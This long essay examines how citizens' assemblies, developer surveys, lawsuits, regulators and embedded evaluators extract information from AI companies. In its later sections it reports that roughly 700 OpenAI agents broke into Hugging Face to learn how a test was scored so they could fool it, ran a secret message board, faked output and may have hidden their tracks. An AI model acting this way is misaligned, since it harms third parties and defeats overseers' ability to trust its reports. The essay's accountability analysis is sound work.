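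An assembly acting as a witness could question the evaluators instead of Altman or Amodei, because the evaluators would already have the facts and have less to lose by answering plainly. This avoids the main weakness of assemblies, which is that they have no power to demand information. But the evaluators could tell the members only what their agreements with the companies allowed. A government that distrusts the evaluators may also distrust whoever chooses the members and explains the evidence to them. If Beijing helped select the Chinese members, Washington would probably not accept their word, but Beijing is unlikely to accept it otherwise.

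Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding one to the board, according to an article on the Democracy Without Borders website. Company directors can normally inspect the company's records, so assembly members with the same rights could find out more than any outside panel. But they would still depend on managers to tell them what to look for, as Helen Toner's complaint about Altman and the start-up fund suggests.

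### Campaigns for more assemblies

Other proposals would give citizens a regular place in AI policy but would not require developers to answer them. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* sets out a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". About 30 organisations, mostly charities and research institutes, support the campaign. In July 2026 it sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

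The campaign's slogan includes the word "accountability", but its stated goals are to ensure that the people AI affects can influence decisions, which in Bovens's terms is consultation. A toolkit with a standard set of questions for developers could bring the campaign closer to accountability. A company would find it harder to ignore the same question from hundreds of local assemblies than from one.

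In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies summarises a 2024 paper that set out five ways to involve citizens from around the world. For example, regional panels could comment on scientific reports before a summit, or an expert body could pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. One of the five would use online platforms to send the public's views to companies as well as policymakers, but none would require a company to respond.

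In Ireland, a joint committee of legislators from the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics. The recommendation was one of 85 in the committee's first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and the committee repeated it in a second report in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, cited teenagers' worries and an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

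These are reasons to ask Irish people what they want their country to do. Ireland would also be a convenient place to question developers, because Google, Meta and OpenAI run their European business from Dublin. An assembly has no legal power to compel witnesses, but Irish parliamentary committees can obtain it. The assembly could choose the questions and publish the answers, and a committee could call in any company that refused to answer.

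### Cost, speed, expertise and capture

Assemblies are expensive. France spent more than €5 million on its 150-member climate convention, while a letter from a legislator costs almost nothing. That sum is small compared with what developers spend on computing, but an assembly is still a poor way to obtain a single date or percentage. The money is easier to justify if the members also decide which risks are acceptable, which can't be done by letter.

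Citizens' assemblies are also slow. The Swiss assembly met in November and published its report in February. The European panel took three months, and organisers need more time beforehand to recruit members and prepare materials. A developer can release several models in that time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of random selection, argues that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up. That may be true of panels whose members already know the subject, but the first meeting still takes months to arrange.

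A better answer, from Xiyue's (2026) *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is to give assemblies work that doesn't need to be fast. They are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear to pursue it, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident while it is happening. For instance, an assembly could not have helped to stop OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. But it could have said a year earlier how soon a company should have to report such a break-in, and it could ask OpenAI afterwards whether it had met that deadline.

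An assembly can also be held too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares holding a global assembly on AI now to holding one on climate change in the early 1970s. The members of a climate assembly then might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, and governments might have cited that conclusion for years. The post also predicts that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries.

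The Swiss results partly support this prediction. In the survey, 63% of people were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the members' opening message called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. But none of the five issues the members chose was about losing control of AI, and their detailed proposals dealt mainly with matters such as jobs, education, copyright and cybercrime. Perhaps they thought Switzerland could do something about these matters. Also, none of the speakers named in the report runs tests on the most powerful models.

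In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that an in-person global assembly may take too long. In August 2026 she proposed starting with an online consultation, in which chatbots would ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI and produce a first draft of a global constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. If there was time, national assemblies and finally a global one would revise it. The constitution would have no legal force, but she hopes it would gain influence over the years, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

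This is faster because it uses services that already reach about a billion people each. But the companies that own those services would run the first round of a consultation on how to govern them. Landemore acknowledges this problem and adds that language models tend to understate the diversity of people's moral views. Using several models and publishing their disagreements would help, as she suggests, though a few developers would still control all of them. Her questions are also for the public to answer, so the companies would find out what people want without disclosing anything about themselves.

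Assembly members' lack of expertise is more of a problem for judging answers than for asking questions. Just over half of the people in the Swiss survey said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. But a good question can be simple, like Joanna Stern's about YouTube. The difficulty comes when a company says it has "mitigated" a problem and the members can't tell whether that means much. They would need an adviser in the room who works for them and has no connection with the company.

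Capture is harder to deal with, because somebody has to organise an assembly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that random selection protects panels from capture. It does make members hard to bribe or lobby in advance, but it doesn't stop organisers from favouring one side when they choose the speakers or define the topic. The Swiss assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and named the Apertus project and EPFL, which hosted the assembly, as examples of possible recipients. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and left with a more favourable view of AI than they had when they arrived. They may have learned more about it, and nothing suggests that anyone steered them. But people who have spent four days as a university's guests, with one of its professors as their main teacher, are poorly placed to notice what the professor left out.

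Organisers could reduce the risk by letting members spend part of the budget on witnesses they choose, and by publishing every invitation and reply. The public could then see if a developer had declined, as readers can when a reporter prints a refusal, or if the organisers had never invited it.

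## What do alignment assemblies reveal about the developers who take part?

A citizens' assembly can invite a developer to answer questions, but in an alignment assembly, and in the similar surveys that companies run themselves, the developer seeks answers from the public. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how Anthropic had an AI system interview its users in December 2025, when people from 159 countries told it their hopes and fears. What the public learns about the company depends almost entirely on what the company publishes afterwards.

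### How votes became rules

The best-documented case is an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran in 2023. At the time, Anthropic trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles that its own staff had chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when members of the public wrote the list instead.

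The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275.

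Software sorted the participants by how they voted and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree, the score is only 0.45, even though about three-quarters of all participants agree. Statements needed a score of roughly 0.72 to get into the constitution.

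The test is stricter than majority rule, although the legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of rule by the majority. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, 56% of participants agreed that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% disagreed, but the organisers left the statement out because the two groups were too far apart. This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it also favours rules that hardly anyone would argue about.

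Finally, the organisers reworded the successful statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". One model uses an instruction like this to pick the better of two responses, and the new model is trained on those choices.

Several of the organisers' decisions affected the result. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because early trial participants who hadn't were confused. At the time, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The moderators also removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, since a chatbot couldn't do so, and participants never voted on it. AI agents now can report illegal activity, and OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account has shown how much the question matters.

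### What the two constitutions showed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and wanted AI to accommodate people with disabilities.

The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. People who tried them found them about equally helpful, and rated the staff-written version very slightly better at avoiding harm. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model was more likely to decline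 to give political opinions.

This result suggests that the rules Anthropic's employees had chosen made a model somewhat more biased than rules from a thousand members of the public did. An interviewer would have had trouble learning this from an executive, who probably wouldn't have known it. The finding is limited because the difference was small and the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

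Anthropic also published the votes and the code, so anyone can change the cut-off and see which rules would have been included. Its earlier blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives examples of rejected statements, including "AI should be an ordained minister", and explains why they were rejected. The team also reported that it had trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had nothing to do with the public's principles, and called this "likely a mistake". It doubted that it could have done the training without constant help from the method's inventors, which matters for any government hoping to repeat the exercise without a developer.

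Outsiders cannot test the public's model, however, because Anthropic never released it. The company disclosed information only about the experiment, so nobody who took part learned how Anthropic decides that a model is safe enough to sell.

### OpenAI's two surveys

CIP's project with OpenAI came a few months earlier. Over two weeks in June 2023, about 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and could submit their own. Two of the most popular statements were that people should fully understand these systems and that there should be enough regulation. Worries about too much regulation ranked last. Andresen wrote on OpenAI's forum that the results would inform the company's tests of its models and its criteria for releasing them.

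OpenAI's formal response was vaguer. Democracy Technologies reports that the company promised research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations" but listed no specific steps. OpenAI does not appear to have said that the survey influenced any later test or release decision. It may have used the results without saying so, but the participants have no way to find out.

In its next large survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views on the behaviour set out in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should act. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might make, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, but OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to it.

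Participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, chance would produce 50%. The participants were agreeing with one model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, though OpenAI presents the result as broad agreement with the rules themselves. The company acknowledges that another model might interpret them differently. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

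OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested in the responses. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of them, which clarifies a rule more than it changes it. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it wasn't manipulative. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and makes clear that this content may concern a particular politician or party.

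OpenAI turned down two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write political messages tailored to particular people, and the company refused because someone could use this to target voters individually on a huge scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and product work first.

OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored messages is a good one. Participants considered one request at a time, and a single persuasive letter looks harmless unless you think about ten million of them. People could later compare the company's reason for delaying erotica with what it did. Seven weeks afterwards, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT that December, and OpenAI then postponed it. So the delay was more than a polite refusal, although the company had evidently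 underestimated the work.

The survey's most useful product may be its data. In January 2026 OpenAI released thousands of criteria, written or rated by participants, for what a good response to a particular request should do or avoid. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use these to score any model's responses. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time, so the score is only a rough guide. The criteria also conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. Still, a university could use the data to test whether each new version of ChatGPT comes closer to what these participants wanted, without OpenAI's help.

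### What the companies did with the public's views

Any participant could reasonably ask what the company did with their answers. The table applies the five checks to what the developers have disclosed about this.

| Developer and occasion | What it disclosed | Responsive | Specific | New | Checkable | Settled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the 2023 risk survey | It would pursue research in line with the recommendations | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
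| Anthropic, after the 2023 experiment | It trained a test model and published the votes and the resulting rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude 3 in March 2024 | It added one principle, on respect for disability rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| OpenAI, after the 2025 survey | It reworded a rule on political content, refused one request and postponed another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
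| Anthropic, on its new constitution in January 2026 | It thanked outside experts and did not mention a public process | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

These scores are higher than most executives get in interviews, partly because a company loses little by explaining how it handled a survey. OpenAI's answer would get its fifth point once someone had matched every promised change to a later edition of the Model Spec.

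The Claude 3 principle is the clearest case of public input reaching a product that people use. Anthropic took it from the 2023 experiment, in which participants asked for more attention to disability. One principle is a small result from 38,252 votes, but it is more than Anthropic had promised, which was only to train a test model.

The public's influence is much harder to find in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had sought feedback from outside experts and asked earlier versions of Claude for input. This frustrates the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the company had shown public input to be practical and in some ways better, then published 79 pages that neither mention the experiment nor use any of its lessons.

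The claim about lessons is slightly overstated. The public wanted balanced information, and Claude's new constitution also calls for it on contested questions. Anthropic hasn't said whether it took this idea from the experiment or arrived at it independently, so participants cannot tell whether they had any effect. It is also unclear what happened to the disability principle when the new constitution replaced the old list.

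Anthropic had a practical reason not to repeat the process. The old constitution was a list of one-line rules, which people can easily vote on. The new one mostly explains the reasons for Claude's values, because the company thinks a model that understands the reasons will cope better with unfamiliar situations. Nobody has a good way for a thousand people to vote on a long argument. But they could compare possible responses to difficult requests, as OpenAI's participants did, and Anthropic could publish what it changed as a result. The company has continued to consult outsiders. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes its discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

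Publishing the constitution also has some value in itself. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write it, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that it lets people see what the company is trying to do and tell a model's intended behaviour from its faults. He was speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic, and he acknowledged that the document doesn't cover all of the company's models. Abiri notes that Anthropic told a *Time* journalist in an interview that the models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the constitution. That is a more important fact about Anthropic than anything the 2023 participants learned.

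### Forums where participants ask experts

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs online forums that let members of the public question experts. Participants read a briefing, discuss it in small groups and agree on questions for a panel. They fill in the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers can see whether discussion changed their minds. Meta and Stanford held a forum on generative AI on 28 and 29 October 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025 several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, backed a Stanford forum on AI agents that used the same method.

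These forums allow more discussion than Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements but never talk. But participants put their questions to experts, whose job is to help them form an opinion. A professor can explain how chatbots generally store conversations, but the panel can say how long Meta keeps them only if it includes someone from Meta who is free to answer.

The document that Reuters obtained in 2025, not a forum, revealed to the public what Meta allowed its chatbots to say to children. Stanford designed its forums to measure considered opinion, not to investigate Meta, but a small change would let them do some of both. A company that sponsors a forum could put an engineer on the panel that answers participants' questions, and promise written answers to any the panel couldn't address. With 1,500 people in groups of about ten, a forum would produce many questions, and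 reporters could use any that the company declined to answer.

### An assembly and a law in Taiwan

Taiwan's government ran an assembly that had more effect on companies than any of these. CIP had worked with the Ministry of Digital Affairs on a 2023 consultation about generative AI. In March 2024 the ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss AI and false information online. About 450 took part, in groups of around ten. One of the main problems was fraudulent social media ads, many of which used faked images of celebrities to sell bogus investments.

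That July the legislature passed a law against fraud. It requires large platforms to disclose who commissioned and paid for an advertisement, and whether it uses a faked likeness of someone. A platform that breaks the rules can be liable, along with the fraudster, for a victim's losses.

Fraud was already a serious political issue in Taiwan, so the government would probably have acted without the assembly. Tang and other supporters credit the assembly with showing that ordinary people would accept strict rules, which made it harder for platforms to present those rules as censorship. The assembly seems to have extracted no new facts from the companies, but the law requires platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement.

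The difference is that Taiwan's ministry could turn the recommendations it received into a bill, whereas Anthropic's participants had to rely on Anthropic to act on theirs. A legislature can also apply a rule to every company, including those that would never volunteer for a consultation. Taiwan's law covers advertising platforms, though, and a government would find it harder to regulate a developer whose models run entirely in another country.

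### Participation washing

Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned about "participation washing" in a 2020 paper, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. A company can make its product look fair and accountable by involving the public, while keeping every important decision for itself. The people involved may also do useful work for the company, such as rating its model's responses, with little recognition and no say in how the company uses the results.

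OpenAI's surveys are open to part of this criticism. The company describes its consultations as helping to "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a strong claim for a survey of 1,000 people whose suggestions it can reject. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. Users and business customers cannot override the highest rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules it has no other way to get around.

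The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) have a reasonable reply. Divya Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that "we need to start with where the decisions are being made", and that a series of imperfect pilots was more useful than spending ten years designing a perfect process. She hopes that companies will eventually have to consult the public, and a working example makes such a requirement easier to propose. CIP took no money from either developer, kept editorial control, and never claimed that the Anthropic experiment gave the public authority over Claude. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, CIP calls the model's test results a success but says it is more excited about the process than about the model.

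That defence was stronger in 2023, because a first pilot only has to show that something is possible. Three years later, neither company has committed in advance to adopting what the public chooses, even on a minor rule. Developers have good reasons not to promise this for everything. A thousand Americans cannot represent Claude's users in other countries, and participants who consider each request on its own may miss a danger that the company knows about. But a developer could pick a few questions of taste, such as how readily a chatbot should offer its opinion, and agree to follow the result.

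Organisers could also ask for information in return for their help. A company that wants a credible public process needs somebody independent to run it, which gives CIP and Stanford some bargaining power. They could require the company to answer the participants' ten most popular questions, or to report a year later on what it did with each recommendation. Either requirement would have shown whether the 2023 risk survey ever affected a release.

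Anthropic's own polling suggests that Americans want legal liability for harm more than they want consultation. In a survey of 51,993 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), 47% put legal liability among their top three choices for what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

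## Do courts, regulators and outside investigators learn more?

People who can demand or inspect a company's records usually learn more than reporters, legislators or citizen panels, but much of what they learn stays confidential. Many of the Americans Anthropic surveyed wanted legal liability and independent watchdogs, both of which depend on someone seeing those records.

### Four ways to reach the records

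In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, normally for up to seven hours per witness, whereas a senator gets five minutes to ask questions. If a company refuses, the judge can order it to comply and penalise it. The lawyers exchange most of the material in confidence. The public sees only what either side puts in court filings that the judge doesn't seal.

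A regulator can require companies to answer questions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can do this to study an industry even when it suspects nobody of breaking the law, and a company that doesn't answer risks daily fines. The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets, so it usually publishes a report that combines the companies' answers.

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can investigate a company under consumer protection law before deciding whether to sue. The attorney general can request information by letter or legally require it by subpoena. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so most attorneys general have a public mandate as well as legal power. The company's answers normally stay private during the investigation.

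A developer can also agree to give outsiders access. They may see records within weeks that a court would take years to obtain, but the developer decides which records they see and for how long.

### What lawsuits brought out

When Meta released its Llama 3 model in 2024, it said the training data came from publicly available sources, much as Mira Murati said of Sora. A group of authors was already suing the company. In January 2025 their lawyers filed internal messages showing that Meta had used LibGen, a huge online library of pirated books. According to one memo, Meta's AI team got approval after the question went up to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. Under oath, Zuckerberg said he hadn't really heard of LibGen. The memo and his testimony could both be true if somebody described the plan to him without naming the library. No interviewer had known enough to ask about this.

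Meta asked the court to keep parts of these documents secret. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect information that competitors could use. The public therefore learned what Meta had done, even though the authors largely lost the case. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on the main copyright question because the authors had made the wrong arguments.

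In a similar case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup wrote in a June 2025 ruling that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, at least five million of them from LibGen. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In an internal planning document unsealed in January 2026, Anthropic called this Project Panama and wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The number of pirated books scores five on the answer test because a judge stated it after seeing the evidence.

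Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought and train on them, but could not build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about three months before a trial at which its executives would probably have had to testify in public. Settlements often keep information from coming out in this way, but this one also lets authors search a list of about 480,000 titles to see whether the payment covers their books. Few authors had any other way to find out whether a developer had copied a particular book.

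Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, accuses its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case produced testimony about the company's management. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". A journalist's book had already described the memo, but Sutskever confirmed it under oath.

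The lawyers also got Sutskever to explain what he had based the memo on. Much of it came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. His testimony proves that he made the accusation, but not that it was true. The senators who questioned Jensen Huang had no time to press him on the basis for his "belief" that Nvidia had not knowingly supplied smugglers.

Court filings also included private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017, when the founders were discussing whether to set up a for-profit company. He worried about telling Musk that they were committed to remaining a non-profit, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp is a type of for-profit company.) OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had left out the context, including Musk's own support for a for-profit structure at the time. An executive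 would be unlikely to volunteer such a note to an interviewer, and a reporter who didn't know it existed couldn't ask for it.

Musk also owns a competitor, xAI, and stood to gain if the case damaged OpenAI. Litigants choose their questions to win, so the authors asked about books and had no reason to ask about safety tests. Each side quotes the documents that help it most. The other side can correct a misleading extract by filing the rest of the document, which is an advantage over a leak, but the public sees the correction only if the case doesn't settle first and the judge leaves the filing unsealed.

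Courts can even obtain logs. In the *New York Times* case, a judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Greg Casar later requested different logs. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts must keep the conversations confidential, so readers of the *Times* cannot see them either.

### What the states have demanded

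The attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman on 3 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. They also warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if evidence disappeared, but they asked the company no questions. They took their facts from press reports and the two companies' posts, so at that stage they knew little beyond what was already public.

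Three weeks later one of them used a stronger power, announcing a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, it makes 16 requests under the state's consumer protection law. One covers every unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, a subject Senator Richard Blumenthal could only raise by letter.

Alabama's request for the name of everyone who raised a safety concern is more troubling. It could have turned up the two employees' warnings that were missing from OpenAI's reply to Casar, because it covers any safety concern, not only warnings of "such an incident". But the state also learns which employees complained, and some of them may have spoken up on the understanding that their names would stay inside the company. Alabama could have asked for the warnings first, and for names only where it needed to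 interview someone.

OpenAI responded that it would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It published the report two days later. New York had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The company's answers to the two subpoenas do not appear to be public.

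### What regulators have published

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they test for harm, enforce age limits and make money from keeping users engaged. The companies' answers might show how many other children had conversations like the ones Megan Garcia's and Matthew Raine's sons had. The FTC has published its questions but apparently no findings. A regulator can reasonably take longer than a reporter to check evidence, but the FTC's earlier study of social media companies took almost four years, so a child who was 13 when it began was nearly 17 when the FTC reported.

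The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, fine companies for giving misleading information and, as The Next Web notes, make them restrict or withdraw a model. Nobody outside knows whether the Commission has used these powers, because its AI Office publishes nothing about their use. It is also unclear whether the duty to report serious incidents covered the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was internal and never on the European market.

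The EU's most useful contribution to public knowledge may be its requirement that developers publish a summary of what they trained a model on, including the websites that supplied the most scraped material. Such a summary could answer Joanna Stern's question about YouTube. But a model on the market before August 2025 doesn't need one until August 2027.

California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in 2025, reporters could only point out that it had broken its promise. California can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anyone can compare these documents on the companies' websites, though the companies still write them.

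Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office, usually within 15 days. These reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only under certain conditions. The best-known AI incident of 2026, which involved OpenAI's agents, may not have met the definition because the agents injured nobody.

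### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the only outsiders who have published a close study of its records of the break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, beginning on 29 July. OpenAI let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. That probably explains why Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the period as 7 to 13 July, even though Greenblatt was one of the three investigators.

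METR accepted no payment, but it did use free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and began with a selection of about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. A legislator who finds a gap in a written reply has to send another letter, as Casar did, and hope for a fuller answer.

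OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut details of how it had trained and used its unreleased model, and some figures on the scale of the test. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they note, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Because readers can't see the cuts, that statement is worth more than the usual assurance from a company.

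They could not run the model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.

Some things they could not establish:

- Whether the agents had tampered with their own records in ways too subtle to detect. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, and all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.
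- Whether agents had hidden their tracks after 13 July, when they went further into OpenAI's own systems.
- Whether the AI tools that analysed the transcripts had misled them. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

The agreement also excluded some of the questions legislators cared about most. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or how well the company had investigated it. They found that OpenAI gave approval on 7 July to restart its tests, but their seven questions did not include who gave it. They also did not check when OpenAI noticed the attack, so the company's statement that it took 11 days to notice still lacks the confirmation needed for a fifth point.

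The review did correct the early picture of the attack. The public had heard of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and the attorneys general had written that OpenAI's agent broke in to steal an answer key. The investigators found that about 700 agents took part. Most of them could already produce the answers and seemed to want to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could fool it. The correction matters for safety because securing the answer key better would not have removed that motive.

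OpenAI deserves some of the credit for these corrections. Its staff revealed the agents' secret message board at a conference on 5 August, before the review appeared, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside work informed its analysis. The investigators did not see that report before its release or check its claims. The two documents therefore support each other less than their joint publication might suggest.

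METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although the staff stood by their conclusions. Reporters who depend on access face the same pressure and rarely admit it in print. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

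### Have the companies kept their promises of access?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company followed its own safety rules and to report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. If both companies kept these promises, outside evaluators would know the answers to many of the questions that Casar and Josh Hawley sent.

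Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four published detailed terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

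| Evaluator and developer | Team and period | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Described as employee-like | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Free to talk only with approved staff; OpenAI must join or clear other substantive conversations | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
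| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on any further requests | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Someone reading employees' ordinary messages might have found the warnings that OpenAI left out of its letter to Congress.

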